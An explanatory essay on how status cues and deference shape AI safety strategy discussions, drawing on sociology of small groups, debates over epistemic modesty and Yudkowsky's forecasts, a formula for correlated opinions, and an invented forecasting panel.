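# Status cues and deference in AI safety strategy discussions

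## Status, deference and how AI safety strategy is discussed

AI safety is the field that tries to keep advanced artificial intelligence from doing serious harm. Much of its work is technical, such as testing models for dangerous abilities. The field also has to make strategic decisions about which risks to take up first, where money and staff should go, and what to ask of companies and governments. Small groups make many of these decisions in meetings at companies, charities and foundations, where most attendees know one another by reputation.

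Reputation can help a group discussing AI safety strategy, because people often earn it by being right. It misleads the group when members defer to a well-known colleague on a question where that colleague knows no more than anyone else. Psychologists and sociologists have studied both effects for decades, mostly in settings unrelated to AI.

### Status, deference and related terms

*Status* is the respect and influence that a group gives a member, whether or not the member has earned it on the question at hand. Anderson, Hildreth and Howland (2015), in *Is the Desire for Status a Fundamental Human Motive?*, define it as the respect, admiration and voluntary deference that others give a person, and they distinguish it from power and financial success. A retired surgeon at a dinner party has no power over the other guests, but they turn to the surgeon when someone mentions a sore knee. They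 may well also defer to the surgeon about house prices, on which a surgeon has no special expertise.

In *The Significance of Status*, Ridgeway and Markus (2022) argue that groups grant influence this way because their members depend on one another. If a talkative member who knows little about the problem ends up with more influence than a quiet one with experience, everyone's results suffer, so members press one another to defer to whoever seems most useful to the common effort. People who try to take influence without the competence to justify it tend to meet resistance. In a 1989 study by Ridgeway and David Diekema, the other members of decision-making groups turned on people who did this. The weakness of this arrangement is that groups reward perceived value, which can differ from actual value.

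Nobody can see expertise directly. Bunderson and Barton (2010) point out in *Status cues and expertise assessment in groups* that members have to infer it from visible signs, which are not equally accurate. These signs, which include job titles, fluent speech, confidence and fame, are called *status cues*. A hospital visitor who asks the person in the white coat for medical advice is relying on one. Cues affect even people who distrust them. Ridgeway and Markus give the example of a work group in which some members have Ivy League degrees. Everybody knows what the others will expect of those graduates and adjusts to it, whether or not they think the degree means much.

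Status cues are sometimes worth following. The research that Bunderson and Barton review suggests that groups do better when they correctly identify their more expert members and defer to them. It also shows that groups pick the wrong people often enough to waste much of what their members know.

*Deference* means adopting someone else's view in place of one's own, or instead of forming one. *Epistemic deference* rests on the belief that the other person knows better, as when a traveller asks a friend who used to live in Lisbon where to eat. *Deference to authority* rests on a role or a social agreement. An orchestral violinist plays a passage at the conductor's tempo while privately thinking it too fast, because the players could not stay together if each chose their own. The two kinds are harder to tell apart in an office, where an employee may start by working on the boss's assumption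 because that is the job, and a year later believe it without having looked into it.

An *independent impression* is what a person would believe from the evidence and arguments alone, before giving weight to what others believe. An *overall view* is what the person believes after taking others' opinions into account. Suppose a house buyer decides that a damp patch comes from a leaking gutter, but three surveyors all blame rising damp. The buyer's independent impression is still that the gutter is to blame, but the sensible overall view is rising damp, and the buyer should spend money accordingly. If one surveyor then points to a tide mark of salt on the plaster, the buyer has evidence as well as the surveyor's opinion, and that evidence can change the independent impression too.

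The distinction matters most when a group counts how many people hold a view. If nine people have relied heavily on a tenth, the ten matching overall views are little more evidence than one person's judgement.

Facts can be spread unevenly too. *Shared information* is what every member of a group knows before a discussion, and *unshared information* is what only one member knows. Two friends planning a walk have both read the forecast, but only one has heard that the footbridge is closed. If that friend never mentions it, they will plan a route over the closed bridge. Psychologists call a decision a hidden profile when members can identify the best option only by pooling their unshared information.

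*Calibration* is how closely someone's stated confidence matches how often they are right. A well-calibrated weather forecaster who announces a 70% chance of rain on a hundred days will see rain on about seventy of them. Calibration is separate from sounding sure, so a forecaster who says 55% all year may be perfectly calibrated.

### What a strategy question is

Strategy questions are about what to do, or what to expect in order to decide what to do, when no experiment will give the answer in time. Examples include how to split a budget between technical research and policy work, how soon to expect AI systems that outperform human experts, and whether people who care about safety should work at frontier laboratories, the companies that build the most capable models.

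Experts are split on such questions. *Big Picture AI Safety*, a set of interviews with 17 AI safety experts published by the research organisation FAR AI, found support for more governance work alongside enthusiasm for technical programmes. Three respondents said the field had long underrated public outreach and policy. Asked what the first human-level system would look like, which bears on how soon to expect one, seven respondents thought it would resemble the large language models of the day with some additions, while four leaned towards something quite different. Those answers date from 2023 and early 2024, and models have changed a great deal since.

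The debate over working at frontier laboratories sharpened in the autumn of 2026. In *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio (2026), whose research helped make modern AI possible, urged safety-minded employees to resign. He granted that there are real reasons to stay, including far better access to information and resources. In *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, Benton (2026) described leaving the AI company Anthropic for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI companies' systems. When another Anthropic researcher quit that September, key staff who remained publicly endorsed the view that AI companies may be racing towards catastrophe, according to *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026). People who agree about the danger can evidently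 disagree about where to work, perhaps because they differ on how much one employee can change from inside, or on whether taking part is wrong even if it helps.

Bengio's letter is also an example of a status cue. It addresses researchers whom Bengio trained and those who trained on Bengio's work, all of whom have every reason to respect its author. Bengio founded LawZero, a non-profit that is looking for such people. Neither fact makes the arguments worse, but a reader still has to ask how persuasive they would be if someone else had written the letter.

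The three questions require different kinds of knowledge. The date when machines will outperform experts is a forecast, which people can eventually check. The best budget split is a judgement about cause and effect, and nobody will ever see what the rejected split would have achieved. Deciding where to work involves both a causal judgement and a moral one about complicity. Epistemic deference makes most sense on the forecast, where one person may plainly know more than another. It is much harder to say who knows better about complicity.

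### Why status could matter more than in weather forecasting

A weather forecaster makes a prediction every day and learns by the next day whether it was right, so an employer can judge even a famous forecaster by their record. Strategy questions about AI provide almost no such record.

If a pessimist gives a treaty a 5% chance of coming into force by 2030 and an optimist gives it 20%, the absence of a treaty by then favours the pessimist by only 0.95 to 0.80, or about 1.2 to 1. After a four-year wait, an observer who began with equal trust in the two should be 54% confident that the pessimist had the better number. If two weather forecasters differed in the same way on each of 100 separate days, and the rare event happened on five of them, the record would favour the one who said 5% by roughly 12,000 to 1. Where records are as thin as in the treaty case, a group deciding whom to trust has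 little to go on except reputation.

The field is also small. Organisations working explicitly on AI safety employed roughly 1,100 people full-time in 2025, though that figure leaves out many academics who do related work. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* describes researchers and funders who share offices, friends and partners, mostly in London and the San Francisco Bay Area. One foundation, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), had put more than $205 million since January 2024 into groups working on advanced AI. The article warns that people in such a close network may mistake groupthink for truth. Transformer discloses that Coefficient Giving is its own main funder, so the criticism comes from within the network. The article also concedes that close ties let people share information quickly and that academic fields have cliques of their own. Close ties are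 a particular problem for strategy meetings, whose members may already have heard the same arguments from the same few people.

Many of those arguments are hard to check. Nine of the 17 experts interviewed for *Big Picture AI Safety* worried about the field's reliance on certain theoretical arguments for AI risk. One of them, the researcher Alex Turner, complained that people underestimate how hard it is for every claim in a long chain to hold. If an argument has ten independent steps and each is 90% likely to be true, the chance that all ten hold is about 35%. A listener who cannot examine every step is tempted to judge the argument by who is making it. Outside review might do this checking, but it is patchy because many safety researchers publish on forums and preprint servers and regard conferences as too slow. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic offered a partial defence in the same interviews.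 He said that researchers did the most abstract work before there were highly capable general-purpose models to experiment on, and that the best work had since become empirical. That answers the complaint fairly well for technical research, but less well for questions such as how states will behave in 2030.

*Big Picture AI Safety* starts from the observation that many ideas about the field's direction exist only in people's heads and in lunchtime conversations at AI companies and shared offices. Its interviewer spoke to people between March 2023 and February 2024, and asked them to answer as far as possible from their own model of the world rather than from others' opinions. Four respondents said, unprompted, that many in the movement do not think enough for themselves. One, Ole Jorgensen, suspected that people often defer "when they don't even realize they're deferring". These answers do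 not show how common the problem is. The sample was neither large nor representative, and it included nobody from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an influential early organisation whose founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, is at the centre of the field's best-known dispute about deference. But private discussion does make deference more likely, because people who were not there tend to hear the conclusion and who holds it, without the reasoning.

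None of this measures how much status sways actual AI safety meetings, but it gives reasons to expect a larger effect there than among people whose predictions are tested every day. The same conditions are also a reason to defer, since a newcomer who cannot check a long argument may well do better to trust someone who has spent ten years on the subject. But poor feedback weakens the evidence about whom to defer to just as much as it weakens the newcomer's own judgement.

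### The panel

An invented panel will serve as the running example. Its five members do not exist and do not stand for real people.

Five people must estimate the chance that a binding international limit on frontier AI training is in force by the end of 2030. Ana is the famous founder of an organisation that everyone in the field knows, and Ben is its head of research. Chloe is a treaty specialist. Dev is a security engineer who knows what an inspector could detect inside a data centre. Eli joined the field this year from a government office that licenses exports.

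The panel needs to define its terms before anyone offers a number, or the members will answer different questions. Here, "binding" means that states have accepted a legal obligation, so voluntary pledges do not count. "In force" means that the obligation already applies on 31 December 2030, so signatures alone are not enough. The limit must cap the training of the most capable models in some way and cover at least the United States and China.

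The panel has plenty of shared information. Garekar (2026), in *Singapore proposes a UN framework convention on AI safety*, reported that Singapore's foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, had called for the convention at the United Nations in September 2026, but had said it was too late to ask for a pause. In the same week Aguirre (2026), in *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race*, written for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risks, welcomed leaders' calls for pacing and coordination but asked for practical solutions. In his letter, Bengio describes a discouraging precedent. In 1946 the United States offered to place the atomic bomb under international control, and the plan failed within a year. This is only one precedent, and states did later bring binding nuclear limits into force with the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1970.

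Other relevant facts are each known to only one member. Chloe knows that a framework convention often contains general duties and leaves hard limits to a later agreement. The 1992 climate convention, for example, set no binding national caps on emissions; the Kyoto Protocol, which did, came into force in 2005. A reader who takes Singapore's proposal as a sign that a cap is close might lower their estimate after learning this. Dev can say whether governments could verify a cap at all, and Eli has seen how long it takes officials to agree on what counts as a restricted chip. Ana has spoken privately with ministers and company heads, and may have the best sense of who would sign. Ben understands how quickly cheaper training methods could make a limit on computing power obsolete.

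So Ana's fame is no reason to ignore her or to take her word over Chloe's on ratification. The panel's task is to reach a group judgement based on what its members know rather than on whom they admire.

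## Telling whether a shared view rests on deference

Suppose that before the meeting, each of the five panel members puts the chance of a binding limit at about 5%. Their agreement is good evidence if they all worked out the figure separately, but not if Ana said it first at a conference and the others picked it up. To judge how much weight the figure deserves, one has to ask where each member got it.

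Picking up the view from Ana would not be foolish, because people often have good reasons to defer. If a group treats deference as shameful, its members will mostly learn to hide it. Effective altruists, who try to work out how to do the most good with their money and careers, have argued for years about how much deference is healthy. That argument is relevant to how the AI safety field reaches its views, since many people came to the field through effective altruism.

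### Why deferring often makes sense

Nobody has time to look into everything. Cotton-Barratt (2022) points out in *Deferring* that, for most questions, a person can find somebody else who would judge better given the same facts. Deferring is then correct for anyone who wants accuracy above all and will make the effort to find that better judge. People can also defer partially. For example, someone choosing between two jobs might let their friends' advice settle a close call, but not overturn a clear preference.

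Lewis (2017), in *In defence of epistemic modesty*, defended a much stronger claim, that people should give their own conviction no more weight than that of one other equally capable person. In Lewis's example, Adam and Beatrice are equally good at identifying trees and have told each other everything they know about a particular tree, yet Adam is 80% confident that it is an oak and Beatrice only 40%. An outsider who knows only that the two are equally reliable should say 60%, because favouring either of them would produce larger errors over thousands of such trees. Adam also knows that he is no more reliable than Beatrice, so he should say 60% too. Even if he still finds the leaf shape convincing, he already took it into account in reaching 80%, so giving it extra weight now would count it twice.

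The argument for averaging gets stronger with more people. If their guesses scatter independently around the truth, the expected error of the average shrinks with the square root of their number, so the average of ten guesses has about a third of the error of one guess, and the average of a hundred has a tenth. When others know far more, Lewis thinks splitting the difference gives too much weight to one's own view. A person with a sundial should ask someone with an atomic clock for the time instead of averaging the two readings.

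People who distrust experts often point to their biases. Lewis replies, "How are you better?" Economists may lean left or right, but so do amateurs, who also know less economics. Somebody who thinks they have found evidence that the experts missed can publish it and see whether the experts change their views. If the experts barely change them, the evidence was probably weaker than it looked.

Telling everyone to think for themselves can cause distress. In *How I Formed My Own Views About AI Safety*, Nanda recalled hearing as a newcomer that an "inside view" was necessary, meaning a worked-out argument that does not rely on other people's opinions. Nanda took this as a duty to settle, before graduating, whether AI was dangerous and which research would help most, though many clever people disagreed about both. The anxiety almost drove Nanda out of the field. Nanda later doubted that accuracy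 was much of a reason to form an inside view, since it is easy to find people who are smarter and have thought for longer, and to believe them. Forming an independent view on a narrow topic takes years of a PhD, and whether AI threatens humanity is harder than most thesis questions.

Nanda did find other reasons for having one's own view, such as motivation and the many small decisions that research involves. If ten good safety researchers all believe different things and only one is right, a newcomer should give each a 10% chance of being right, but will get more done by choosing one at random and fully adopting that person's outlook at work. What people work on is therefore poor evidence of what they believe, so a field's opinions can't be reliably inferred from its job titles.

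This case for deference is weaker for AI strategy than for trees. Nanda is more willing to disagree with moral philosophers than with algebraic geometers, because mathematicians find out whether their proofs work. Lewis's rule is to find the relevant experts, believe them if they agree, and have little confidence in any answer if they do not. But it can be hard to say who the relevant experts are. Lewis notes that in the early 1940s, specialists in explosives would probably have denied that a vastly more powerful bomb was coming, while the physicists on the Manhattan Project would have said it was. The panel could consult treaty lawyers, diplomats or AI researchers, and might get three different answers. Lewis's advice would then be to stay uncertain rather than adopt the view of the most famous person.

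### What a copied view lacks

The AI safety researcher Tsvi Benson-Tilsen has written several essays against careless deference, while accepting that everyone has to defer on most things. In *Dangers of deference*, Benson-Tilsen (2022) observed that a copied opinion comes without the detailed thinking that produced it, so the person who copies it cannot act on it well or revise it correctly. Suppose Ana gives a limit a 5% chance of being adopted because one powerful minister opposes it. The minister resigns, and Ana moves to 15%. Ben, who copied only the number, reads about the resignation but doesn't know that it matters.

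Benson-Tilsen also worried that deference reduces curiosity. Someone who plans to defer has little reason to look for information, so the group as a whole takes in less. People may also infer a respected person's beliefs from that person's behaviour and adopt them, even when the behaviour was for show. If people then choose whom to trust by seeing who already has followers, those with followers tend to attract more.

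Lewis is enthusiastic about deference but accepts that it can lead to double counting. Suppose Adam gives a claim 80% and Beatrice privately gives it 40%, but after hearing Adam she announces 60%. Charlie also privately thinks 40%. He averages the two figures he has heard with his own and gets (80 + 60 + 40)/3, or 60%. He should have averaged the three private impressions, which gives (80 + 40 + 40)/3, or about 53%. Charlie has counted Adam's view one and a half times, because Beatrice's 60% was already the average of Adam's figure and her own. Nanda describes how this can grow into an information cascade, in which people copy earlier choices and ignore their own evidence. In Nanda's example, Bob doubts Alice's judgement but gives in when he sees that Nanda agrees with her, and Charlie then sees three people who agree.

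Lewis and Nanda both recommend keeping two estimates, an independent impression and an overall view. Lewis thinks the independent impression is usually more useful to share, because listeners can combine it with others without counting anyone's opinion twice. A commenter on *In defence of epistemic modesty* preferred that people share both, and feared that calls for modesty would in practice lead them to share only the overall view, the least helpful option for a group.

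Another commenter had simulated a crowd guessing a cow's weight one person at a time, each combining a fresh observation with the crowd's average so far. The more the guessers deferred to the average, the more slowly the crowd approached the true weight. Yet as long as the crowd was less than about 78% deferential, a single guesser did best by repeating the average and relying on others to look at the cow. The commenter had not published the simulation and warned that its results depended on the modelling assumptions, so the 78% figure should not be applied to meetings, but the incentive to leave the looking to others is plausible.

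Yudkowsky rejects the principle of modesty. He argues that good reasoning uses all the available evidence, including what people know about their own methods. Someone who has spent years practising techniques against bias should therefore not treat themselves as just another person who believes their own methods are good. He also doubts that anyone applies modesty consistently. Most people on Earth believe in a god, so an atheist who refuses to average in their views is already using personal judgement about whom to ignore. Lewis responds by putting the probability of theism at roughly 10%, discounting the number of believers because they did not reach their belief independently of one another. But he concedes that weighing such matters soon begins to resemble the first-hand reasoning that modesty was supposed to replace.

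Yudkowsky illustrates his alternative to modesty with a mistake of his own. He and a colleague, Anna Salamon, disagreed about how to teach people to ignore sunk costs, the money or effort they can no longer get back. He wanted to write a careful script for local groups, while Salamon wanted to find volunteers and improvise. They spent about two months on the script, and it failed. Outsiders would have backed Yudkowsky, who then had the more impressive reputation for teaching such things. Afterwards he became slower to disagree with Salamon once she had heard his reasons. He deferred to her because of what he had seen of her judgement, even though the status cues favoured him.

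Lewis and Yudkowsky differ mainly on whether people can tell in advance when the experts are wrong. Lewis told commenters that Yudkowsky's circle had one big success, taking AI seriously early, and little else to justify its confidence. One commenter thought the same record was very strong. The early success complicates both positions, because the field would not exist if its founders had deferred to mainstream opinion about AI, but recognizing a danger early does not make someone right about how to respond to it.

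### Garfinkel, Ngo and Yudkowsky's forecasts

In 2022 Yudkowsky wrote that misaligned AI, meaning AI whose aims conflict with human ones, was virtually certain to kill everyone. The governance researcher Ben Garfinkel thought many readers, especially newcomers, were adopting this pessimism because it came from Yudkowsky. Garfinkel (2022) argued in *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* that people should give Yudkowsky's estimates no more weight than those of any other smart person who had spent a long time on the subject.

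Garfinkel's evidence was a list of Yudkowsky's old predictions. Until at least 1999, when he was about 20, Yudkowsky expected transformative nanotechnology by 2010 at the latest, with human extinction as the default result. In 2001 he apparently thought his small team would build an AI that surpassed human level, probably around 2008 or 2010. In a 2008 debate with the economist Robin Hanson, he imagined a few programmers in a basement, with little computing power, producing a system that rapidly took over the world. Garfinkel called the examples cherry-picked, said a fuller survey would make Yudkowsky look better, and put the chance of later wanting to correct something in the post at about 50%.

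Richard Ngo, another AI researcher, replied that Garfinkel was judging someone who develops new ideas by the standards used for forecasters. People who develop new ideas make big claims and get some of them wrong, while others have better records because they have never made such claims. Ngo agreed that Yudkowsky was overconfident, but thought readers should correct for this and still give his general outlook more weight than almost anyone else's, because the main use of deference on large questions is to learn which ideas to take seriously. Ngo also noted that judging people by their public statements rewards those who state cautious overall views, which already draw on other people's opinions, and penalises those who state their independent impressions. A community that defers to the people with the best records may therefore end up relying on views that are themselves partly based on deference.

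Garfinkel answered that originality and accuracy differ, and that for people deciding what to do, it matters whether the risk is 5% or 99%. The researcher Rohin Shah gave the example of preventing a pandemic that would wipe out humanity, which does lasting good only if AI does not kill everyone anyway. Someone who puts the AI risk at 50% should halve the value of such work, while someone at 99.99%, a figure Shah had heard attributed to Yudkowsky, should divide it by 10,000. Others in the thread guessed that Yudkowsky's real figure was nearer 95%, which would still mean dividing by 20.

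A month later, in *Making decisions using multiple worldviews*, Ngo (2022) proposed deferring to the advice that follows from a worldview instead of to its probabilities. In the earlier exchange, Ngo had suggested that each worldview should guide decisions on the questions that are most important according to it. A funder might then leave its pandemic budget alone but include Yudkowsky's ideas in the training of young researchers. This keeps one extreme number from outweighing everything else. But the funder still has to decide how much weight to give each worldview, and Shah thought that moving even a fifth of one's resources on that basis was a large change.

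After the discussion, Garfinkel published a list of the post's flaws. He wrote that its main claim needed far more support, because he had never weighed Yudkowsky's mistakes against his strengths. He also said he should have explained that the examples were the first that came to mind from his reading of old papers and mailing lists. But he stood by the claim that deference to Yudkowsky shapes opinion. He thought Yudkowsky's gloomy essay had caused a great stir without containing significant new arguments, and he could not imagine an essay by someone else having nearly the same effect. This is an informed observer's impression, since nobody published the same essay under an unknown name to compare the reactions, and some readers may have responded to the writing itself.

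How a chair should judge a guest depends on what the meeting has to produce. If the panel is listing ways a treaty could fail, Ngo's advice is good, and an original thinker with a poor forecasting record may be the most useful guest. If the panel has to produce a probability, Garfinkel's question about the guest's past probability estimates is hard to avoid.

### Benson-Tilsen, Dai and the neglect of politics

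Benson-Tilsen made a different form of the argument in *The problem of graceful deference* in November 2025. He called Yudkowsky the best strategic thinker on the danger of AI, but blamed deference to him for a major error. People trying to reduce the danger, he argued, had put too much into technical research and too little into "social victory", which means persuading everyone not to build AI with general abilities like a human's. As an example, he said that if asked in 2016 why he was working on decision theory, the mathematical study of rational choice, he would have given an elaborate argument about designing safe agents. He now wishes he had said that it was mainly because Yudkowsky worked on it, and because it seemed interesting and he knew some mathematics.

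He thought many people had made the same mistake because they were all following one lead, and that no one person was to blame. He suspected something similar of the widespread belief that such AI was less than ten years away, which he considered overconfident and less of a consensus than it seemed. AI has advanced quickly since then, which counts in favour of the shorter forecasts. But a forecast can turn out well even if most of the people who held it had copied it from two or three others.

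In the comments, Wei Dai, a researcher who has long written about decision theory and AI risk, objected to calling Yudkowsky the best strategist. Dai thought Yudkowsky had been wrong to believe that a small, safety-minded team could win a race to build advanced AI, to not worry that this ambition would inspire rivals, and to concentrate on one danger at the expense of several others. He said these mistakes had seemed obvious at the time and that he had argued against them. He also held Yudkowsky largely responsible for others' excessive deference, because Yudkowsky wrote in a highly confident style and did not explicitly discourage them from deferring. Dai thought people planning to spend a career on the subject could have become experts on these questions first.

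Benson-Tilsen replied that even one of the questions could take a career to answer, especially for someone just starting out, and that he had told dozens of newcomers to stop trying so hard to defer. He argued that people had deferred to the best strategist available and it had still gone badly. Another reader summed up the disagreement as whether people had deferred too much or deferred to the wrong person.

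Both diagnoses come from people who were involved, and neither man measured anything. Other explanations fit the same history. A movement that attracted mathematicians might have chosen mathematical work without Yudkowsky's influence, and many of its members may have thought that persuading the whole world to hold back was hopeless. Experiments have shown that confident speakers can sway listeners more than their knowledge justifies, which makes Dai's account plausible, but they cannot show how much Yudkowsky's style mattered. Simple arithmetic does support Benson-Tilsen on one point, since people who all follow the same person will make the same mistakes, however good that person is.

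### How many opinions a group really has

Suppose n people estimate the same quantity. Each person's error averages zero in the long run and has variance σ² (the average squared error). Let ρ be the correlation between any two people's errors. It is 0 if the errors are independent and 1 if everyone always makes the same error.

To find the variance of the group's average, add up the n individual variances and the n(n − 1) covariances, each equal to ρσ², and divide by n². The result is σ²(1 + (n − 1)ρ)/n. With independent errors it would be only σ²/n. Dividing σ² by the group's actual variance therefore gives the number of independent people whose average would be just as accurate:

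effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Twenty colleagues with ρ = 0.5 are equivalent to 20/10.5, or about 1.9, independent people. With ρ = 0.2, they are equivalent to 20/4.8, or about 4.2. Three independent people, each as accurate as one of the colleagues, would be more accurate together than all twenty colleagues at ρ = 0.5.

| Correlation of errors (ρ) | 5 people | 20 people | 200 people | Ceiling (1/ρ) |
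|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 20 | 200 | none |
| 0.1 | 3.6 | 6.9 | 9.6 | 10 |
| 0.2 | 2.8 | 4.2 | 4.9 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 1.7 | 1.9 | 1.99 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.25 |

The ceiling exists because part of each person's error is common to everybody. The common part has variance ρσ², and the private part has variance (1 − ρ)σ². Averaging cancels private errors, since some people guess too high and others too low, but it leaves the common error unchanged. The variance of the average therefore can't fall below ρσ², the variance that 1/ρ independent people would achieve. Lewis's hundred guessers would cut the error tenfold if they were independent, but only about 2.2-fold at ρ = 0.2.

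Nobody can measure ρ for a strategy question, because that would require a series of similar questions with known answers. Deference raises ρ, but so do shared training, shared reading and a shared employer, even when every member thinks for themselves. The formula is best used by trying several values of ρ to see whether the decision changes. A plan that looks good only when twenty opinions are treated as fully independent is weak.

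The formula also assumes that everyone is equally accurate. If Ana's typical error is half the size of her colleagues', her estimate has a quarter of the variance, so it is as accurate as the average of four independent colleagues' estimates. That is more accurate than the average of the twenty at ρ = 0.5, so all of them might improve their views by copying her. They would make a mistake only if they then became more confident because all twenty agree.

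### Tracing a view to its origins

A reader can check a real group without knowing ρ, by finding out how many separate starting points its view has. It takes a few private conversations:

1. Ask each person for their independent impression, and write it down. "I don't have a view of my own" is a perfectly good answer.
2. Ask what that impression rests on, and what their overall view rests on. Get names, documents and dates.
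3. Follow anything borrowed back to where it came from. If someone relies on a report, find out whom its authors relied on, and stop only at people who examined the evidence themselves.
4. Count the separate origins, and count people who examined the same piece of evidence as less than fully separate.

Among the panelists, Ben got the 5% figure from Ana at a staff retreat, Dev from a briefing paper whose lead author had interviewed Ana, and Eli from a forum post about that paper. Chloe reached it by comparing how long past treaties took to come into force. Ana based it on talks with ministers and on a lecture by Chloe. So all five estimates trace back to Ana and Chloe, whose views are not fully independent.

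The number of independent endorsements matters a lot. Suppose someone who looks into a claim properly is twice as likely to endorse it if it is true as if it is false. If the odds start out even, five independent endorsements raise the odds that the claim is true to 32 to 1, or about 97%. Two raise them to 4 to 1, or 80%.

The answers to the first question may be more useful than the count. On his own, Dev would have gone higher than 5%, because he thinks inspectors could detect more than diplomats assume. Eli would have gone lower, having watched officials argue for months over a definition. Both had repeated Ana's number instead of sharing what they knew.

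Answers to these questions are not always reliable, because people forget where they learned things. Cotton-Barratt notes that junior colleagues are also tempted to present a borrowed view as their own, because powerful people like to hear that others have independently reached the same conclusion, which suggests good judgement all round. Benson-Tilsen (2025), in *Tools for deferring gracefully*, lists some signs that a person may be deferring without realising it. They may associate the idea with a particular person, feel that everyone knows it, struggle to name evidence that would change their mind, or feel nervous about saying the opposite. None of these signs is proof, but asking "What would change your mind?" is quick, and it would be informative if Ben had no answer.

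The tracing would be easier if people said when they were deferring, as Benson-Tilsen suggests. A member might say, "I think X, mainly because Yudkowsky thinks X." Listeners can then check whether Yudkowsky does think so and argue with his reasons, rather than with a vague sense that everybody agrees. Anyone who has changed a probability after hearing others should give the old one too. Somebody who cannot defend a borrowed view can refer the critic to its source, and the group should accept that as a respectable reply. Benson-Tilsen ranks open deference below original work but well above hidden deference, and admits he uses these tools only a bit himself.

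People who defer to authority should be equally open about it. Cotton-Barratt recommends that an employee who disagrees with an instruction carry it out but tell the boss that another plan looks better. Leaders who need staff to follow a plan should ask them only to follow it, because pressing them to believe in it does more damage to their thinking. If Ana asks her organisation to work on the assumption that no treaty is coming, Ben can do so wholeheartedly. He should still tell the panel that he is working under that assumption, and the panel should leave it out of the count.

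## Who gets heard in a small group, and whom to invite

Dev and Eli both had reasons to doubt Ana's 5% but kept quiet about them. Sociologists have explained in detail how this happens even when everyone in the room wants the right answer. Joseph Berger, Bernard Cohen and Morris Zelditch set out the core of the explanation in 1972 as *status characteristics theory*. Ridgeway later explained how a trait that means nothing at first comes to carry status.

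### From a visible trait to influence

A status characteristic is a trait that people can recognise and whose different forms they associate with more or less competence. Some of these traits concern the task itself, such as mathematical skill in a group doing sums. Others, such as gender, race or education, affect what people expect of someone on almost any task. The theory applies to groups that believe their task has better and worse answers, and that think it right to take one another's opinions into account, as most committees do. The process runs like this:

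1. Members notice a trait on which they differ. Fame is unremarkable in a room full of famous people, but Ana's stands out on the panel.
2. They treat the trait as relevant unless something shows that it is not. Nobody has to argue that founding an organisation makes Ana a good judge of treaties. Somebody would have to argue that it doesn't, which is an awkward thing to say.
3. They form expectations of one another's ability, usually without being aware of it. When members know several things about a person they combine them all, so evidence of a relevant skill can offset a modest job title.
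4. These expectations change how they behave. They ask Ana for her view more often, she offers more ideas, they praise those ideas more readily, and they give way to her when opinions clash.

Everyone then sees Ana talking a lot and others agreeing with her, which looks like proof that she is the most capable person there. Each member also takes the others' deference as a sign that the whole group accepts the ranking. This can happen without anyone comparing her judgement with Chloe's.

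To test the theory, researchers usually have a participant and a partner answer the same question separately. The participant then sees the partner's answer and can change their own. The researchers secretly control the partner's answers so that the two disagree nearly every time. They record how often participants keep their first answer, which people should do more often if they think they are more able than the partner.

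Bianchi and Walker (2026), in *Constructing Stability*, ran this experiment with a made-up trait. The participants, all white female undergraduates, chose between paintings by Klee and Kandinsky and were then told they had a "response style" called S2 or Q2, which was assigned at random. They were also told that S2 people had done well, and Q2 people badly, at ranking equipment for survival on the Moon. Each participant then worked with a supposed partner of the opposite type to judge which of two black-and-white patterns contained more white. The partner was a recording that disagreed in 20 of 23 rounds. According to a line fitted to the results, S2 participants kept their own answer in about 79% of disagreements and Q2 participants in about 49%.

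The formula for that line is P(s) = m + q(eₚ − eₒ). P(s) is the proportion of disagreements in which a participant keeps her initial position, and eₚ and eₒ are what she expects of herself and of the other person. The number m is how often people in this population keep their position when they expect the same of both, and q is how strongly a difference in expectations affects P(s) in this setting.

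The expectations come from chains of association. An S2 participant might reason that she is S2, that S2 people are capable, and that capable people do well at this task, so she will succeed. In the theory, that four-link chain has a strength of about 0.136, and a five-link chain through the contrast with Q2 people has a strength of about 0.054. Each chain closes part of the gap to 1 that the other leaves, so eₚ = 1 − (1 − 0.136)(1 − 0.054), or about 0.18. The partner's value is −0.18, and the difference between them is 0.37. With m at 0.64 and q at 0.40, the formula gives 0.64 + 0.40 × 0.37, or 79%, for S2 participants, and 0.64 − 0.40 × 0.37, or 49%, for Q2 participants.

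A line with two adjustable numbers can pass through any two averages, so the good fit is weak support for the arithmetic about chains. The 30-point gap is more reliable. It also carried over, somewhat weakened, to a second task with a new partner, guessing the meanings of words in an unfamiliar language. Q2 participants thought it more important than S2 participants did to change an answer in order to agree, so they may have given way partly because it seemed proper.

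Bianchi and Walker dropped 34 of their 134 participants, some because they had grown suspicious, and the study consisted of a single session with strangers. The Q2 participants weren't being foolish, since they had heard that people like them did worse and had no way to see who was right. But that evidence was about survival on the Moon, and they applied it to patterns and foreign words. Ana's reputation rests on far more than a made-up label, but people can extend it in the same way, from running an organisation to predicting what states will ratify.

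### What makes people look able

Strangers who don't know each other's labels judge one another by behaviour. Cameron Anderson and Gavin Kilduff of the University of California, Berkeley, studied which behaviour impresses strangers. In their first experiment, according to TIME's *Competence* (2009), they divided 68 students into same-sex teams of four and offered $400 to the team that best organised an imaginary environmental charity. Team members then rated one another, and outside observers rated them from video. Both groups rated the people who had spoken up most as the most competent.

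Those people may have had more to contribute, so the second experiment used mathematics problems from a business school admissions test. The researchers knew each student's score on the mathematics section of the SAT, the American college entrance exam, but the teammates did not. Teams again rated the students who spoke most often as the best at mathematics. Students also gained credit for giving the second or third answer, or for agreeing with someone else's. Yet the students with the highest ratings had not given the most correct answers, and Scientific American's *Confidence Wins over Smarts* reports that the leaders' SAT scores were on average the same as everyone else's. Management Issues' *survival of the loudest* quotes Anderson's figures, in which the most dominant quarter of students gave answers 63% of the time and the least dominant quarter 36%, though the two groups were equally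 competent. Someone who answers nearly twice as often as an equally able colleague can expect to make nearly twice as many mistakes, but the teammates seem to have remembered the answers better than the mistakes.

In 94% of cases the team adopted the first answer anyone called out, even though the others could have checked it on paper. This may have done little harm if the first answer was usually right, but it means that whoever spoke first nearly always decided the team's answer. Anderson's explanation was that dominant people "jumped in first and nobody questioned what they said".

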